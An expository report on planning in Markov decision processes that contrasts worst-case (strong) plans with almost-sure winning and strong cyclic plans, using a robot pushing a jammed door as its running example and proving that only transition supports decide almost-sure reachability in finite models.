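# Almost-sure winning and contingent planning: chance versus an adversary in Markov decision processes

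## Markov chains, decision processes and reachability goals

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should act when the results of its actions are partly a matter of chance. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s and is now used in robotics, economics, software verification and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Much of the theory concerns how to collect the most reward. A simpler objective is to reach a goal, such as getting a robot into a room or delivering a message. Researchers use two different standards for success, one requiring that every possible course of events lead to the goal and the other that the agent reach it with probability one.

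### A robot at a jammed door

A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a delivery robot is pushing on a jammed door. On each push, the door opens with probability 0.2 and the robot rolls into the room behind it, or the door stays shut with probability 0.8 and the robot pushes again. This chain has two states, "at the door" and "in the room". Once in the room, the robot stays there. Every state must have a next step, so the model represents this as a step from the room to itself with probability 1. Formally, a Markov chain consists of a set of states $S$, a starting state, and, for each pair of states, the probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. The probabilities of all steps from a given state add up to 1.

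A door that loosens a little with every push does not give a Markov chain on these two states, because the chance of getting through depends on how often the robot has already pushed, not on the current state alone. The usual fix is to include the number of pushes in the state, which makes the model larger because "at the door after three pushes" and "at the door after four pushes" become different states.

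A path is an endless sequence of states that begins at the starting state and in which every step has a probability above zero. If the robot fails twice and then gets through, its path begins door, door, door, room. The chance of that beginning is the product of the chances of its steps:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128.$$

### Choices and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices. In each state the agent picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Give the robot a second thing to try at the door, ramming it:

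| Action at the door | Robot in the room | Door still shut | Door wedged for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| push | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| ram | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If a push fails, nothing changes. Ramming usually works, but one time in ten it wedges the door so firmly that the robot can never get through. The wedged state, like the room, leads only to itself.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, define an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (2026) describes a process in which the decision maker chooses an action available in the current state and receives a reward, the system moves at random to a new state, and these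 steps repeat forever. The order is the same when there are no rewards, as in the robot's case. A Markov chain is an MDP with a single action, as the textbook chapter *Markov Decision Processes* notes.

The table alone doesn't determine how likely the robot is to get into the room, because that depends on what the robot does. In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, a tutorial on the automatic checking of random systems, Kwiatkowska and Parker explain that in any MDP, one can assign probabilities to paths only after every choice has been settled. A policy settles these choices by fixing which action the agent takes, given the history so far.

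A memoryless policy, such as "always push", depends only on the current state. "Push twice, and ram from then on" requires memory, because the robot has to count its attempts while the state stays the same. A policy may also be randomised, assigning probabilities to the actions instead of choosing one. "Toss a fair coin before each attempt, push on heads and ram on tails" is both randomised and memoryless, because the coin has the same odds every time.

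Other authors call a policy a "strategy" or "scheduler", and planning researchers often call it a plan with branches. Kwiatkowska and Parker call it an "adversary", which suits cases where an unknown environment makes the choices the model leaves open. That word is confusing here, because the adversary in debates on this subject is an imagined opponent who picks the *outcomes* of actions, while the agent picks the actions.

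Once a policy is in place, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. For a memoryless policy the new chain has the same states as the MDP. One finds the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ by taking each action's chance of leading there, weighting it by the probability $\sigma(a \mid s)$ with which the policy picks that action, and adding up:

$$P_\sigma(s,s') = \sum_a \sigma(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s').$$

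On each attempt, the coin-tossing robot therefore gets into the room with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45, remains outside a shut door with probability 0.5, and wedges the door with probability 0.05.

The construction is more complicated when the policy has memory. Under "push twice, and ram from then on", the robot's being at the door no longer determines its next action. Kwiatkowska and Parker therefore use whole histories as the states of the new chain, since a history contains everything the policy could need. That chain is infinite even when the MDP is small. Parker (2011) adds, in the Oxford lecture course *Probabilistic Model Checking*, that a policy which needs only finitely many internal modes still yields a finite chain. The chain for the robot that pushes twice and then rams has five states: the room, the wedged door, and three versions of "at the door" (no attempts yet,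 one attempt, two or more).

### From finite beginnings to infinite paths

The probability that a path begins with a given finite sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of those steps. A goal with no deadline concerns whole infinite paths, though, and multiplication is much less useful for these. If a fair coin is tossed forever, each infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability ½ × ½ × ½ × …, which is zero, so adding up the probabilities of individual sequences does not, in general, give the probability of a set of them.

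The solution is to give probabilities to sets of paths. The set of all infinite paths that share a finite beginning is called a cylinder, or a cone, and it gets the probability of that beginning, computed as before. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, compute this probability for an MDP under a policy by starting from 1 and multiplying, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and by the probability that the action leads to the next state. Under the coin-tossing policy, the beginning in which the robot pushes in vain twice and then rams its way in has probability (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.056.

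These probabilities are consistent. Under "always push", the paths that begin door, door have probability 0.8, which is the sum of the probabilities of those that continue to the door (0.64) and those that continue to the room (0.16). Because the same holds for every cylinder, Carathéodory's extension theorem gives exactly one way to extend the probabilities from cylinders to all sets built from them by taking complements and countable unions. So the transition probabilities and the policy, which directly govern only single steps, also determine the probability of events that depend on infinitely many steps.

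### The goal, without a deadline

A reachability goal is the demand that the agent visit some target state at least once. A path meets it if any of its states, at any position, is a target. The set of such paths is one that the theorem covers, since each successful path has a first visit to a target, and one can sort the successful paths by the finite beginning that ends there. No path falls under two headings. The probability of reaching the target is therefore a plain sum over those beginnings, which is how *Bayesian Inference in Quantum Programs* (2025) writes it in its review of ordinary Markov chains. For "always push" the sum is

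$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1-0.8} = 1.$$

"Always ram" reaches the goal with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2² × 0.7 + … = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and otherwise the robot wedges the door. Pushing twice and then ramming gives 0.92, and the coin-tossing policy gives 0.9. "Always push", a memoryless policy, does best. According to Etessami's handbook survey, *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory*, every finite MDP has a memoryless policy that attains the highest probability of reaching a given target.

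A reachability goal has no deadline, so a robot that gets in on its thousandth push meets the goal as fully as one that gets in on its first. Adding a deadline can change which policy is best. Randour's *Model checking probabilistic systems* illustrates the difference with a protocol that resends a message whenever the channel loses it, which happens one time in ten. The message eventually arrives with probability 1, and it arrives within three tries with probability 0.999. The gap is much larger for the robot. Within three tries, "always push" succeeds with probability only 0.488 and "always ram" with probability 0.868, so a three-try deadline reverses the ranking of the two policies.

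Discounting can have the same effect without any deadline. In reinforcement learning, success at step $k$ commonly counts for $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot that always pushes scores about 0.64 and the one that always rams about 0.77, although the second fails permanently one time in eight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, pushing scores higher again, but choosing a factor close enough to 1 requires knowing the probabilities in the table. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a general result from 2022 that no translation of reachability goals into discounted rewards preserves the best policies in reinforcement learning, where the learner does not know the transition probabilities.

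According to the same paper, for a wide family of long-run goals, such as returning to the charger again and again, the best chance of success equals the best chance of reaching a certain set of states. A method for solving reachability therefore provides most of what these harder goals require.

### What is possible and what is probable

The support of an action in a given state is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Pushing has the support {room, door still shut}, and ramming has the support {room, door still shut, door wedged}. If we remove the probabilities from the table and keep only the supports, we get a graph with an arrow from each state and action to every outcome in the support. For Markov chains, Etessami calls this the underlying directed graph.

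Dropping the probabilities loses a lot of information. A door that opens on one push in five has the same graph as a door that opens on one push in a thousand, though the robot needs five pushes on average to open the first and a thousand to open the second. The graph still determines which paths are possible, because an infinite path is possible exactly when each of its steps follows an arrow.

On infinite paths, an event can be possible and still have probability zero. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the standard example of a fair coin tossed until it shows tails. The model allows the coin to show heads for ever, because after each head there is an arrow to another head. But a path of endless heads must begin with ten heads, which has probability 1/1024, and with twenty heads, which has probability below one in a million, and so on. Its probability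 is smaller than every positive number, so it is zero. The same is true of every other infinite sequence of tosses, even though some sequence must come up if the coin is tossed for ever. An impossible event, by contrast, is one that no path of the model contains, such as a wedged door when the robot only ever pushes.

A path made of possible steps can have probability zero only if it is infinite. The probability of any finite initial segment is the product of finitely many positive step probabilities, so it is positive.

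The robot's situation is like the coin's. Suppose it always pushes and sees at every step which state it is in, as the agent does throughout this report unless a section says otherwise. The chance that it is still outside after fifty pushes is about one in 70,000, and the chance that it stays outside forever is zero. Yet the graph has an arrow from the door back to the door, so there is a possible path on which the robot keeps pushing and never gets in. A definition of reaching the goal therefore has to settle whether this policy counts.

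## Two ways to judge a plan: every path, or probability one

Two precise standards exist for judging a policy, and they give opposite verdicts on "always push".

### The definitions

Let $\sigma$ be a policy for an MDP with a starting state and a set $T$ of target states. A path is compatible with $\sigma$ if, at every step, $\sigma$ picks the path's action with positive probability and the next state is in that action's support. These are the paths that remain possible when the agent follows $\sigma$.

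The policy is a worst-case plan if every compatible path visits $T$. It is almost-sure winning if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\text{visit } T) = 1,$$

where $\Pr_\sigma$ is the probability that the MDP and the policy together assign to sets of paths. The difference lies in the compatible paths that miss $T$. A worst-case plan leaves no such paths at all, while an almost-sure winning policy may leave some, provided that their total probability is zero.

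Every worst-case plan is also almost-sure winning, because its set of failing paths is empty and so has probability zero. The converse is false. "Always push" is almost-sure winning but is not a worst-case plan, because there is an endless path on which the door never opens.

A worst-case plan may still involve chance. Suppose the building also has a lift, which lets the robot out at the east or west end of an upstairs corridor with probability ½ each. Each end has a ramp down into the room. "Take the lift, then the nearest ramp" is a worst-case plan, because the robot cannot know in advance where it will come out but gets into the room either way.

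### Why "every path" makes chance an opponent

We can also describe worst-case plans as winning strategies in a game. The agent follows $\sigma$, which we assume for now is deterministic. After each action, an opponent who knows the full history picks any outcome in the action's support, trying to keep the agent out of $T$. Each opponent strategy produces one compatible path, and every compatible path comes from some opponent strategy, because the opponent can pick exactly the outcomes along it. The policy therefore beats every opponent if and only if every compatible path visits $T$.

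The sizes of the probabilities don't matter in this game, because the opponent can choose a one-in-a-million outcome as freely as one with probability one half. If the plan is "always push", the opponent can keep the door shut after every push, forever.

*Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) describes both models as graphs. In an MDP, the agent chooses which edge to follow at some vertices, and at the rest, called random vertices, the edge is drawn with fixed probabilities. A game graph is the same, except that it has vertices where an adversary chooses the edge in place of the random vertices. For the robot, "at the door" is an agent's vertex with edges to "push" and "ram", and "push" is a random vertex with edges to the room and back to the door. If an adversary controls "push" instead, the edges stay the same, but a robot that relies on pushing gets in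 only if the adversary lets it.

Randomising does not help against such an opponent. If a policy chooses between two actions at random, its compatible paths include those that follow either action, and all of them must succeed. Dropping one of the actions only removes paths, so a search for a worst-case plan can ignore randomised policies.

A worst-case plan also limits how long the agent can take to reach $T$. Suppose $\sigma$ is memoryless and some compatible path visits the same state twice before reaching $T$. The opponent can then repeat the stretch between the two visits forever, and the agent never arrives. So under a memoryless worst-case plan, no state repeats before $T$. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) point out in their lecture slides *Principles of AI Planning* that the length of every run is therefore less than the number of states.

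In a finite MDP, a worst-case plan is guaranteed to reach $T$ within some fixed number of steps $N$, even if its policy uses memory and revisits states. Suppose there were no such $N$. Each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, so at least one outcome of the first step must leave arbitrarily long delays possible. The same holds for the second step after that outcome, and so on. Following these outcomes gives an endless compatible path that misses $T$, which a worst-case plan rules out.

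Let $p_n$ be the probability that the agent has visited $T$ within $n$ steps. Every possible finite history has a probability above zero, so $p_N = 1$ exactly when all paths compatible with the policy have reached $T$ by step $N$. In a finite MDP, a worst-case plan is therefore a policy for which $p_n$ equals 1 from some $n$ on, and an almost-sure winning policy is one for which $p_n$ tends to 1. For "always push", $p_n = 1 - 0.8^n$, which tends to 1 but never equals it. For the lift, $p_2 = 1$.

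### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

The worst-case standard took shape in a branch of AI planning that leaves out probabilities. Its models, called nondeterministic domains, list only the possible outcomes of each action (its support). Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, cite work of this kind by Warren (1976) and by Peot and Smith (1992). Their motivating example is a robot hand whose action "pick up object" fails when the object slips.

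In *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998) gave a procedure for finding strong plans, or worst-case plans, which achieve the goal whichever outcomes their actions have. The procedure uses model checking, a family of methods for automatically examining all the behaviours of a system. They built it into a planner called MBP.

Many domains have no strong plan. For example, a hand that can drop a block once can drop it every time. *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*, also published in 1998 by the same three researchers, describes a planner that looks for a plan guaranteed to succeed and, if none exists, falls back on trial and error, such as trying to pick up a block until it works. They claimed that such a plan succeeds provided that a possible exit from the loop "will not be ignored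 forever". The plan cannot ensure this, because it depends on how the world behaves.

In *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999) formally defined trial-and-error plans using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold. At every point in a run of a strong cyclic plan, the run can still terminate, and any run that terminates has achieved the goal. The first condition excludes plans that can get caught in a loop without an exit, and the second excludes plans that give up. When every path continues forever, as in the model used here, giving up is also a loop without an exit, so one condition is enough: the policy can still reach the goal from every state it may lead to.

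*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) puts these notions into one scheme and gives an algorithm for each. A weak plan has some chance of success, a strong plan is certain to succeed, and a strong cyclic plan succeeds by repeated attempts. Four policies for the robot illustrate the scheme.

| Policy | Weak: some path gets in | Strong cyclic: getting in always stays possible | Strong: every path gets in |
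|---|---|---|---|
| take the lift | yes | yes | yes |
| always push | yes | yes | no |
| always ram | yes | no | no |
| wait at the door | no | no | no |

Ramming is not a strong cyclic plan because the robot may wedge the door, after which it has no way in. Every strong plan is strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic plan is weak. In *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, Bonet and Geffner (2019) add that a strong plan is a strong cyclic plan without cycles. They describe strong plans as winning strategies against an adversary and strong cyclic plans as winning strategies against nature.

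A weak plan is the same thing as a policy that reaches the goal with probability above zero, because any path that reaches the goal does so after finitely many steps.

Pistore and Vardi explain these kinds of plan as a game between two players who pick the outcomes of actions, a hostile one who tries to make the plan fail and a friendly one who tries to make it succeed. A strong plan works even if the hostile player picks every outcome, while a weak plan only has to work when the friendly player picks them all. A strong cyclic plan works even if the hostile player picks the outcomes for any finite number of steps, as long as the friendly player picks all the later ones. If the plan is "always push", the hostile player can keep the door shut for a thousand pushes, but the friendly player can open it on the next one. If the plan is "always ram", the hostile player can wedge the door on the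 first attempt, and no later outcome can open it.

There are many further arrangements in which the players take more turns. Pistore and Vardi proved that only eight arrangements, including those with endless alternation, differ in strength for the wide class of goals they studied, which includes keeping a tower of blocks standing. For reachability goals, only weak, strong cyclic and strong remain distinct. When the friendly player gets a turn, that player goes straight to the goal if it can still be reached, and later turns cannot undo the visit.

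The strong cyclic condition does not involve probabilities, but it is very close to almost-sure winning. Bonet and Geffner report a well-known correspondence between policies that reach the goal of an MDP with probability 1 and strong cyclic policies for the model that keeps only the supports. Chatterjee and colleagues call the two problems equivalent, while *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) more cautiously notes "subtle differences".

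One difference is easy to construct. Let the robot toss a fading coin: at its $n$-th opportunity it pushes with probability $1/2^n$ and otherwise does nothing. A successful push remains possible at every point, so the policy meets the strong cyclic condition. But the chance that the robot ever gets in is at most

$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = 0.2.$$

This policy needs unbounded memory to count its opportunities. A memoryless policy cannot vary its choices with the count, and in a finite MDP the two conditions coincide for such policies. Any finite MDP with a strong cyclic plan also has a memoryless one, so the agent can win under one condition exactly when it can win under the other.

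### What "contingent" means

Chatterjee and colleagues contrast almost-sure winning with "strong or contingent planning", by which they mean that all paths must reach the goal. Other writers use "contingent plan" to describe a plan's structure, without specifying how to judge it. Such a plan branches on what the agent finds out, as in "if the lift stops at the east end, take the east ramp". A conformant plan, by contrast, is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out without observing anything.

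*Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) uses the broad sense, in which a policy for an MDP with a limited number of steps is a contingent plan with a branch for each situation the agent might meet. Such a plan can be very large, so the paper presents an algorithm for finding the best plan limited to $k$ contingencies. With $k = 0$, the problem becomes conformant planning. The model keeps its probabilities throughout and has no adversary.

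An earlier paper, *Planning for Contingencies*, describes Cassandra, a planner that prepares for contingencies without using probabilities, and compares it with planners that do use them. According to the paper, one advantage of combining the approaches is that a planner could judge whether a contingency is worth planning for. Under the worst-case standard that judgement is pointless, because a plan fails if it neglects any possible outcome, however rare.

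Whether a policy counts as a contingent plan therefore depends on the author's definition. "Push until the door opens, then drive in" is contingent in the broad sense because it branches on what the robot sees after each push. It is not contingent in the sense used by Chatterjee and colleagues, which requires every path to reach the goal, because it has a path on which the robot never gets in. Using "worst-case plan" for the stricter sense avoids the ambiguity.

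### A loop: M1

Chatterjee and colleagues work through three small systems that separate the two standards. The simplest, M1, is the jammed door with a fair coin. From the initial state $s_0$ the system stays in $s_0$ with probability ½ and moves to the goal $G$ with probability ½. There are no choices to make, so there is only one policy to judge. The probability of having reached $G$ within $n$ steps is

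$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\tfrac12\right)^i = 1 - \frac{1}{2^n},$$

which tends to 1. The answer to the almost-sure question is yes. The answer to the worst-case question is no, because of the one path that stays in $s_0$ forever.

Nebel and Mattmüller illustrate the same structure with two concrete examples. In one, someone hits a coconut that may or may not break, and no number of hits is certain to be enough. In the other, someone builds a house of cards that may collapse at any step. A failed hit leaves the coconut as it was, whereas a collapse undoes all earlier progress, but in both cases the plan has to allow for returning to a state already visited.

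If the system in M1 stays put with probability ⅔ or ¾ instead of ½, the chance of success within $n$ steps becomes $1 - (2/3)^n$ or $1 - (3/4)^n$. The chance of not reaching the goal within twenty steps is less than one in a million for M1 and about three in a thousand for the version with ¾. In all three versions the chance of success tends to 1 as $n$ grows, so the system still reaches the goal almost surely.

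Chatterjee and colleagues warn that an almost-sure analysis does not treat chance as an opponent, even though it ignores the exact probabilities. An opponent who controls the door may keep it shut at every push, even if there are infinitely many. If the door instead opens by chance, with a fixed probability above zero at each push, then infinitely many pushes open it with probability one. This holds whatever the size of that probability, so the analysis does not need the exact number.

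### A loop and a dead end: M2

In M2 the system moves from $s_0$ to one of three states with probability ⅓ each: back to $s_0$, on to the goal $G$, or into a dead end $L$ that it never leaves. The chance of reaching the goal is

$$\tfrac13 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^3 + \dots = \tfrac12,$$

so M2 fails both standards. What matters in this example is which evidence proves which failure.

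The path that stays in $s_0$ forever shows that M2 fails the worst-case standard, but it doesn't show that M2 fails the almost-sure standard, because the path has probability zero. M1 contains the same loop and wins almost surely. M2 fails the almost-sure standard because its first step goes from $s_0$ to $L$ with probability ⅓, and no path leads from $L$ to $G$. That step also violates the worst-case standard, since the path that enters $L$ and stays there never reaches the goal.

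A policy is not a worst-case plan if even one compatible path misses the target, whatever that path's probability. It is not almost-sure winning if the *set* of compatible paths that miss the target has positive probability. Such a set contains at least one path, so a policy that is not almost-sure winning is not a worst-case plan either. The converse does not always hold. For example, the loop in M2 shows that a policy is not a worst-case plan, but it does not show that the policy is not almost-sure winning.

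A policy wins almost surely only if the whole set of paths that miss the goal has probability zero. It is not enough for each of these paths to have probability zero. For example, we can change M2 so that the dead end consists of two states and the system, once there, moves to one or the other at each step by a fair coin toss. Every path that misses the goal then has probability zero, since it contains either endless returns to $s_0$ or an endless series of coin tosses, yet the system still misses the goal half the time.

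### A good action and a bad one: M3

The third example of Chatterjee and colleagues adds a choice between two actions. An example of the same shape, with its own states and numbers, has a robot at a junction:

| Action at the junction | Leads to | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | a revolving door | goal with probability ½, back to the junction with probability ½ |
| $b$ | a narrow bridge | goal with probability ½, dead end with probability ½ |

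A robot that always chooses $a$ succeeds with probability $1 - 1/2^n$ within $n$ rounds, so it wins almost surely. A robot that always chooses $b$ goes onto the bridge once and succeeds with probability ½. A robot that mixes the two has a success probability in between. Trying $a$ twice and then $b$ succeeds with probability ⅞, and tossing a fair coin at every visit to the junction succeeds with probability ⅔.

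Any policy that chooses $b$ with positive probability wins with probability less than one. If the robot reaches the junction by some history of probability $q$ and then picks $b$ with probability $r$, it ends up in the dead end with probability at least $qr/2$. So even when an almost-sure winning policy exists, the agent may need to know which actions to avoid, and finding them takes some work in larger models.

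No worst-case plan exists for this robot. An opponent can defeat $a$ by sending the robot back to the junction every time, and $b$ by sending it to the dead end. The worst-case standard therefore does not distinguish between the two actions, even though the robot can always try again after $a$ fails and may get stuck after $b$.

The almost-sure standard can favour a slow action over a fast one. Suppose the bridge leads to the goal 99 times in 100 and to the dead end otherwise. Then $b$ succeeds with probability 0.99 in a single round, while a robot that always chooses $a$ needs seven rounds to exceed that probability. The almost-sure winning policy is still "always $a$".

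### Whether a guarantee may have an exception

The obvious objection is that the plan doesn't guarantee the robot will get in, because the model contains a path on which it never does.

Indeed, not every path leads into the room. But probability one is the strongest probabilistic guarantee, as Chatterjee and colleagues observe, and probability theory uses it constantly. They compare almost-sure winning to almost-sure convergence, which also allows convergence to fail at exceptional points. The best-known example is the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in repeated fair tosses tends to one half with probability one. An endless run of heads is still possible, just as the robot's pushes could fail forever, so rejecting the robot's guarantee because of this exception would mean rejecting that law too.

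Probability zero is also different from a tiny probability. If a billion robots each push on their own jammed door, the probability that even one of them pushes forever is zero. If each robot instead had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of pushing forever, the probability that at least one would do so is about 0.63.

No one could ever observe an endless run of failed pushes. After any number of failures the robot is still at the door, and from there it gets in with probability one. People can observe a long delay, though, and the objector has a real complaint about that. If the robot always pushes, 21 pushes are enough for a 99% chance of success, and 62 leave a chance of failure below one in a million. Enough pushes can bring the chance of failure below any level above zero, but no fixed number brings it to zero. A worst-case plan does guarantee success by a fixed deadline, and somebody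 who needs the parcel in the room by noon may reasonably insist on that, or at least on a high probability of success by noon.

Requiring success on every path has drawbacks, however. Pistore and Vardi note that it is often impossible to find a plan that achieves the goal in every evolution of a nondeterministic system, while a weak plan is too unreliable. They consider failure "usually acceptable" on a run in which the hand drops the object every time. The worst-case standard also rejects M1, which fails to reach its goal within twenty steps less than once in a million attempts, just as it rejects M2, which fails half the time.

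This defence of probability one assumes that the outcomes occur by chance. Nebel and Mattmüller point out that a positive probability for every outcome is incompatible with an opponent, because the opponent's strategy might exclude some outcomes. Suppose the door is stiff only because someone on the other side leans on it whenever the robot pushes. Then the figure of 0.2 in the table is wrong, and the robot may well stay outside for as long as that person stays there.

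## Why the exact probabilities do not matter in a finite model

Whether "always push" wins almost surely does not depend on how often a push works, as long as it sometimes does. In every MDP with finitely many states and actions, whether a policy wins almost surely depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how likely they are.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a finite MDP, a set $T$ of target states and a memoryless policy $\sigma$. Nothing after the first visit to a target matters, so let every target state lead only to itself. A route from a state to $T$ is a finite sequence of steps that ends in $T$, where each step has positive probability under $\sigma$. The theorem is this:

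*The policy $\sigma$ wins almost surely if and only if every state that $\sigma$ may lead to has a route to $T$.*

"Always push" can lead only to the door and the room, and the room can be reached from both. "Always ram" can also lead to the wedged door, from which the room cannot be reached.

Suppose first that $\sigma$ may lead to a state $u$ that has no route to $T$. Then some finite sequence of possible steps goes from the starting state to $u$, and its probability $q$ is positive. A path that begins with this sequence cannot visit $T$ before $u$, because targets lead only to themselves, and it cannot visit $T$ after $u$. The policy therefore misses $T$ with probability at least $q$. For "always ram", the sequence is a single step and $q = 0.1$.

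Now suppose that every state the agent can reach under $\sigma$ has a route to $T$. Let $n$ be the number of states, and let $m$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the Markov chain that $\sigma$ produces. A shortest route never repeats a state, so it has fewer than $n$ steps, and the agent follows it with probability at least $m^n$. From any of these states, the agent therefore fails to reach $T$ within $n$ steps with probability at most $1 - m^n$.

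An agent that has missed $T$ for $n$ steps is still in a state that $\sigma$ may lead to, and the chain's next steps depend only on that state. The same bound therefore applies to the next block of $n$ steps, and to the one after it. The bounds multiply:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\text{no visit to } T \text{ in } k \text{ blocks of } n \text{ steps}) \le (1 - m^n)^k.$$

Since $m^n$ is positive, the right-hand side tends to zero as $k$ grows. A path that never visits $T$ misses it in the first $k$ blocks for every $k$, so the set of such paths has probability zero, and $\sigma$ wins almost surely.

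The proof uses the finiteness of the model twice. Because there are finitely many states, no shortest route is longer than $n-1$ steps, and because there are finitely many transitions, there is a smallest positive probability $m$. The size of $m$ affects only how fast the bound shrinks. If two MDPs have the same supports, the same memoryless policies win almost surely in both. The exact positive probabilities in a randomised policy do not matter either. For example, a robot that pushes with probability one in a thousand at each opportunity, and otherwise waits, will still get in with probability one.

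The bound is usually very loose. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives a sharper version of the argument for chains in which every state has a route to an absorbing state, one that the system never leaves. For each state, it takes the smallest number of steps in which the system could be absorbed, and the chance that the system is not absorbed in that many steps. The largest of these numbers is the length of a block, and the largest of these chances is the bound on the chance of not being absorbed during a block.

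The textbook's example is a man on a four-block street with corners numbered 0 to 4. At corners 1, 2 and 3 he walks left or right with equal probability. Corner 0 is his home and corner 4 is a bar, and he stays at whichever he reaches first. He has a ½ chance of stopping within one step from corners 1 and 3, and within two steps from corner 2. Every block of two steps therefore gives him at least a ½ chance of stopping, so the chance that he is still walking after twenty steps is at most $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. For the same twenty steps, the bound $(1-m^n)^k$ with $n = 5$ and $m = 1/2$ gives $(31/32)^4$, or about 0.88. The theorem requires only that the bound tend to zero, and both bounds do.

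Researchers in optimisation call such a policy "proper". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, define a proper policy as a memoryless policy that leads to the destination with probability one from every state. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) instead require every state to have a path of positive probability to the destination. By the theorem, the two definitions are equivalent. Both are slightly stronger than almost-sure winning because they also cover states the agent never reaches from its starting point. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the notion to Eaton and Zadeh, who studied how to intercept, in the shortest expected time, a target that moves at random among finitely many states.

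### Policies with memory, and strong cyclic plans

A policy with finitely many internal modes also produces a finite Markov chain, whose states are pairs of a state and a mode. The proof applies to this chain unchanged, with $n$ now counting pairs, and the condition must hold for pairs rather than states. For example, under the policy "push twice, then wait for ever", the robot at the door has a route to the room while it has a push left, because a push might open the door. If both pushes fail, the robot is at the door in a mode that has no route, so the policy succeeds with probability only 0.36.

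The theorem's condition is the one that defines strong cyclic plans. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) also requires the policy to be "closed", meaning that it specifies an action in every non-goal state it may lead to. Every policy in the model used here is closed by definition. So a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP is strong cyclic exactly when it is almost-sure winning.

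The two conditions are not equivalent for the fading coin, a policy that needs unbounded memory. Its chain is infinite, and the chance of a push halves at every opportunity. The chain therefore has no smallest positive probability $m$, which the second half of the proof requires.

The first half of the proof does not require finite memory or a smallest positive probability. A policy that wins almost surely can never reach a point from which the goal is unreachable, because it would reach that point, and so fail, with positive probability. So every almost-sure winning policy is strong cyclic, however much memory it uses.

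We can turn any strong cyclic plan $\sigma$ into a memoryless policy that wins almost surely. Let $W$ be the set of states that $\sigma$ can reach. In each state of $W$, allow exactly the actions that $\sigma$ picks with positive probability after some history ending there.

1. Every possible outcome of an allowed action is again in $W$, because $\sigma$ may lead there.
2. From every state in $W$, some route to $T$ uses only allowed actions. The plan is strong cyclic, so it could itself follow such a route.
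3. Let $d(s)$ be the length of the shortest such route from $s$. The new policy always takes the action with which one of these shortest routes begins. At least one possible outcome of that action is a state at distance $d(s) - 1$.

Under the new policy, the agent never leaves $W$, and from each state in $W$ there is a route that reduces the distance by one at each step until it reaches zero. By the theorem, the policy wins almost surely. For the fading coin, the construction gives "always push".

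In a finite MDP, if any policy wins almost surely, then some deterministic memoryless policy does too. Such a policy exists exactly when there is a strong cyclic plan. Whether there is such a plan depends only on the supports of the transition distributions, that is, on which outcomes have positive probability. The exact probabilities therefore do not affect whether the agent can win almost surely, even if its policy can use unlimited memory.

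Planning researchers have built programs that search for strong cyclic plans without using probabilities, and *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) lists several. Any of these programs can find an almost-sure winning policy for an MDP if given the supports. Conversely, Chatterjee and colleagues point out that their method for finding small almost-sure winning policies also finds small strong cyclic plans.

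### Origins in the checking of random programs

The result for a single Markov chain is textbook mathematics. The idea that the probabilities can also be ignored in systems that involve choices came from computer scientists who wanted to verify programs that use randomness. For example, processes that share a printer may toss coins to decide which goes first.

*Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983) models each process as a Markov chain on a common set of states, and a schedule determines which process moves next. A schedule is fair if it never neglects a process for ever. For finitely many states, the paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the processes to reach a set of goal states almost surely under every fair schedule. According to the abstract, the proof method "depends only on the topology of the transitions", not on the values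 of the probabilities.

Hart and colleagues had a harder problem than the robot's designer in one respect, because they had to account for every fair schedule, including the least helpful, while the designer looks for one good policy. If there is only one process, there is nothing to schedule, and the question becomes whether a single Markov chain reaches its goal almost surely.

Hart and colleagues also used their model to show that coin tossing sometimes gives programs no extra power. A protocol for sharing a resource should let only one process use it at a time and never leave a process waiting forever. They proved that no fully symmetric protocol can ensure both, even with randomness.

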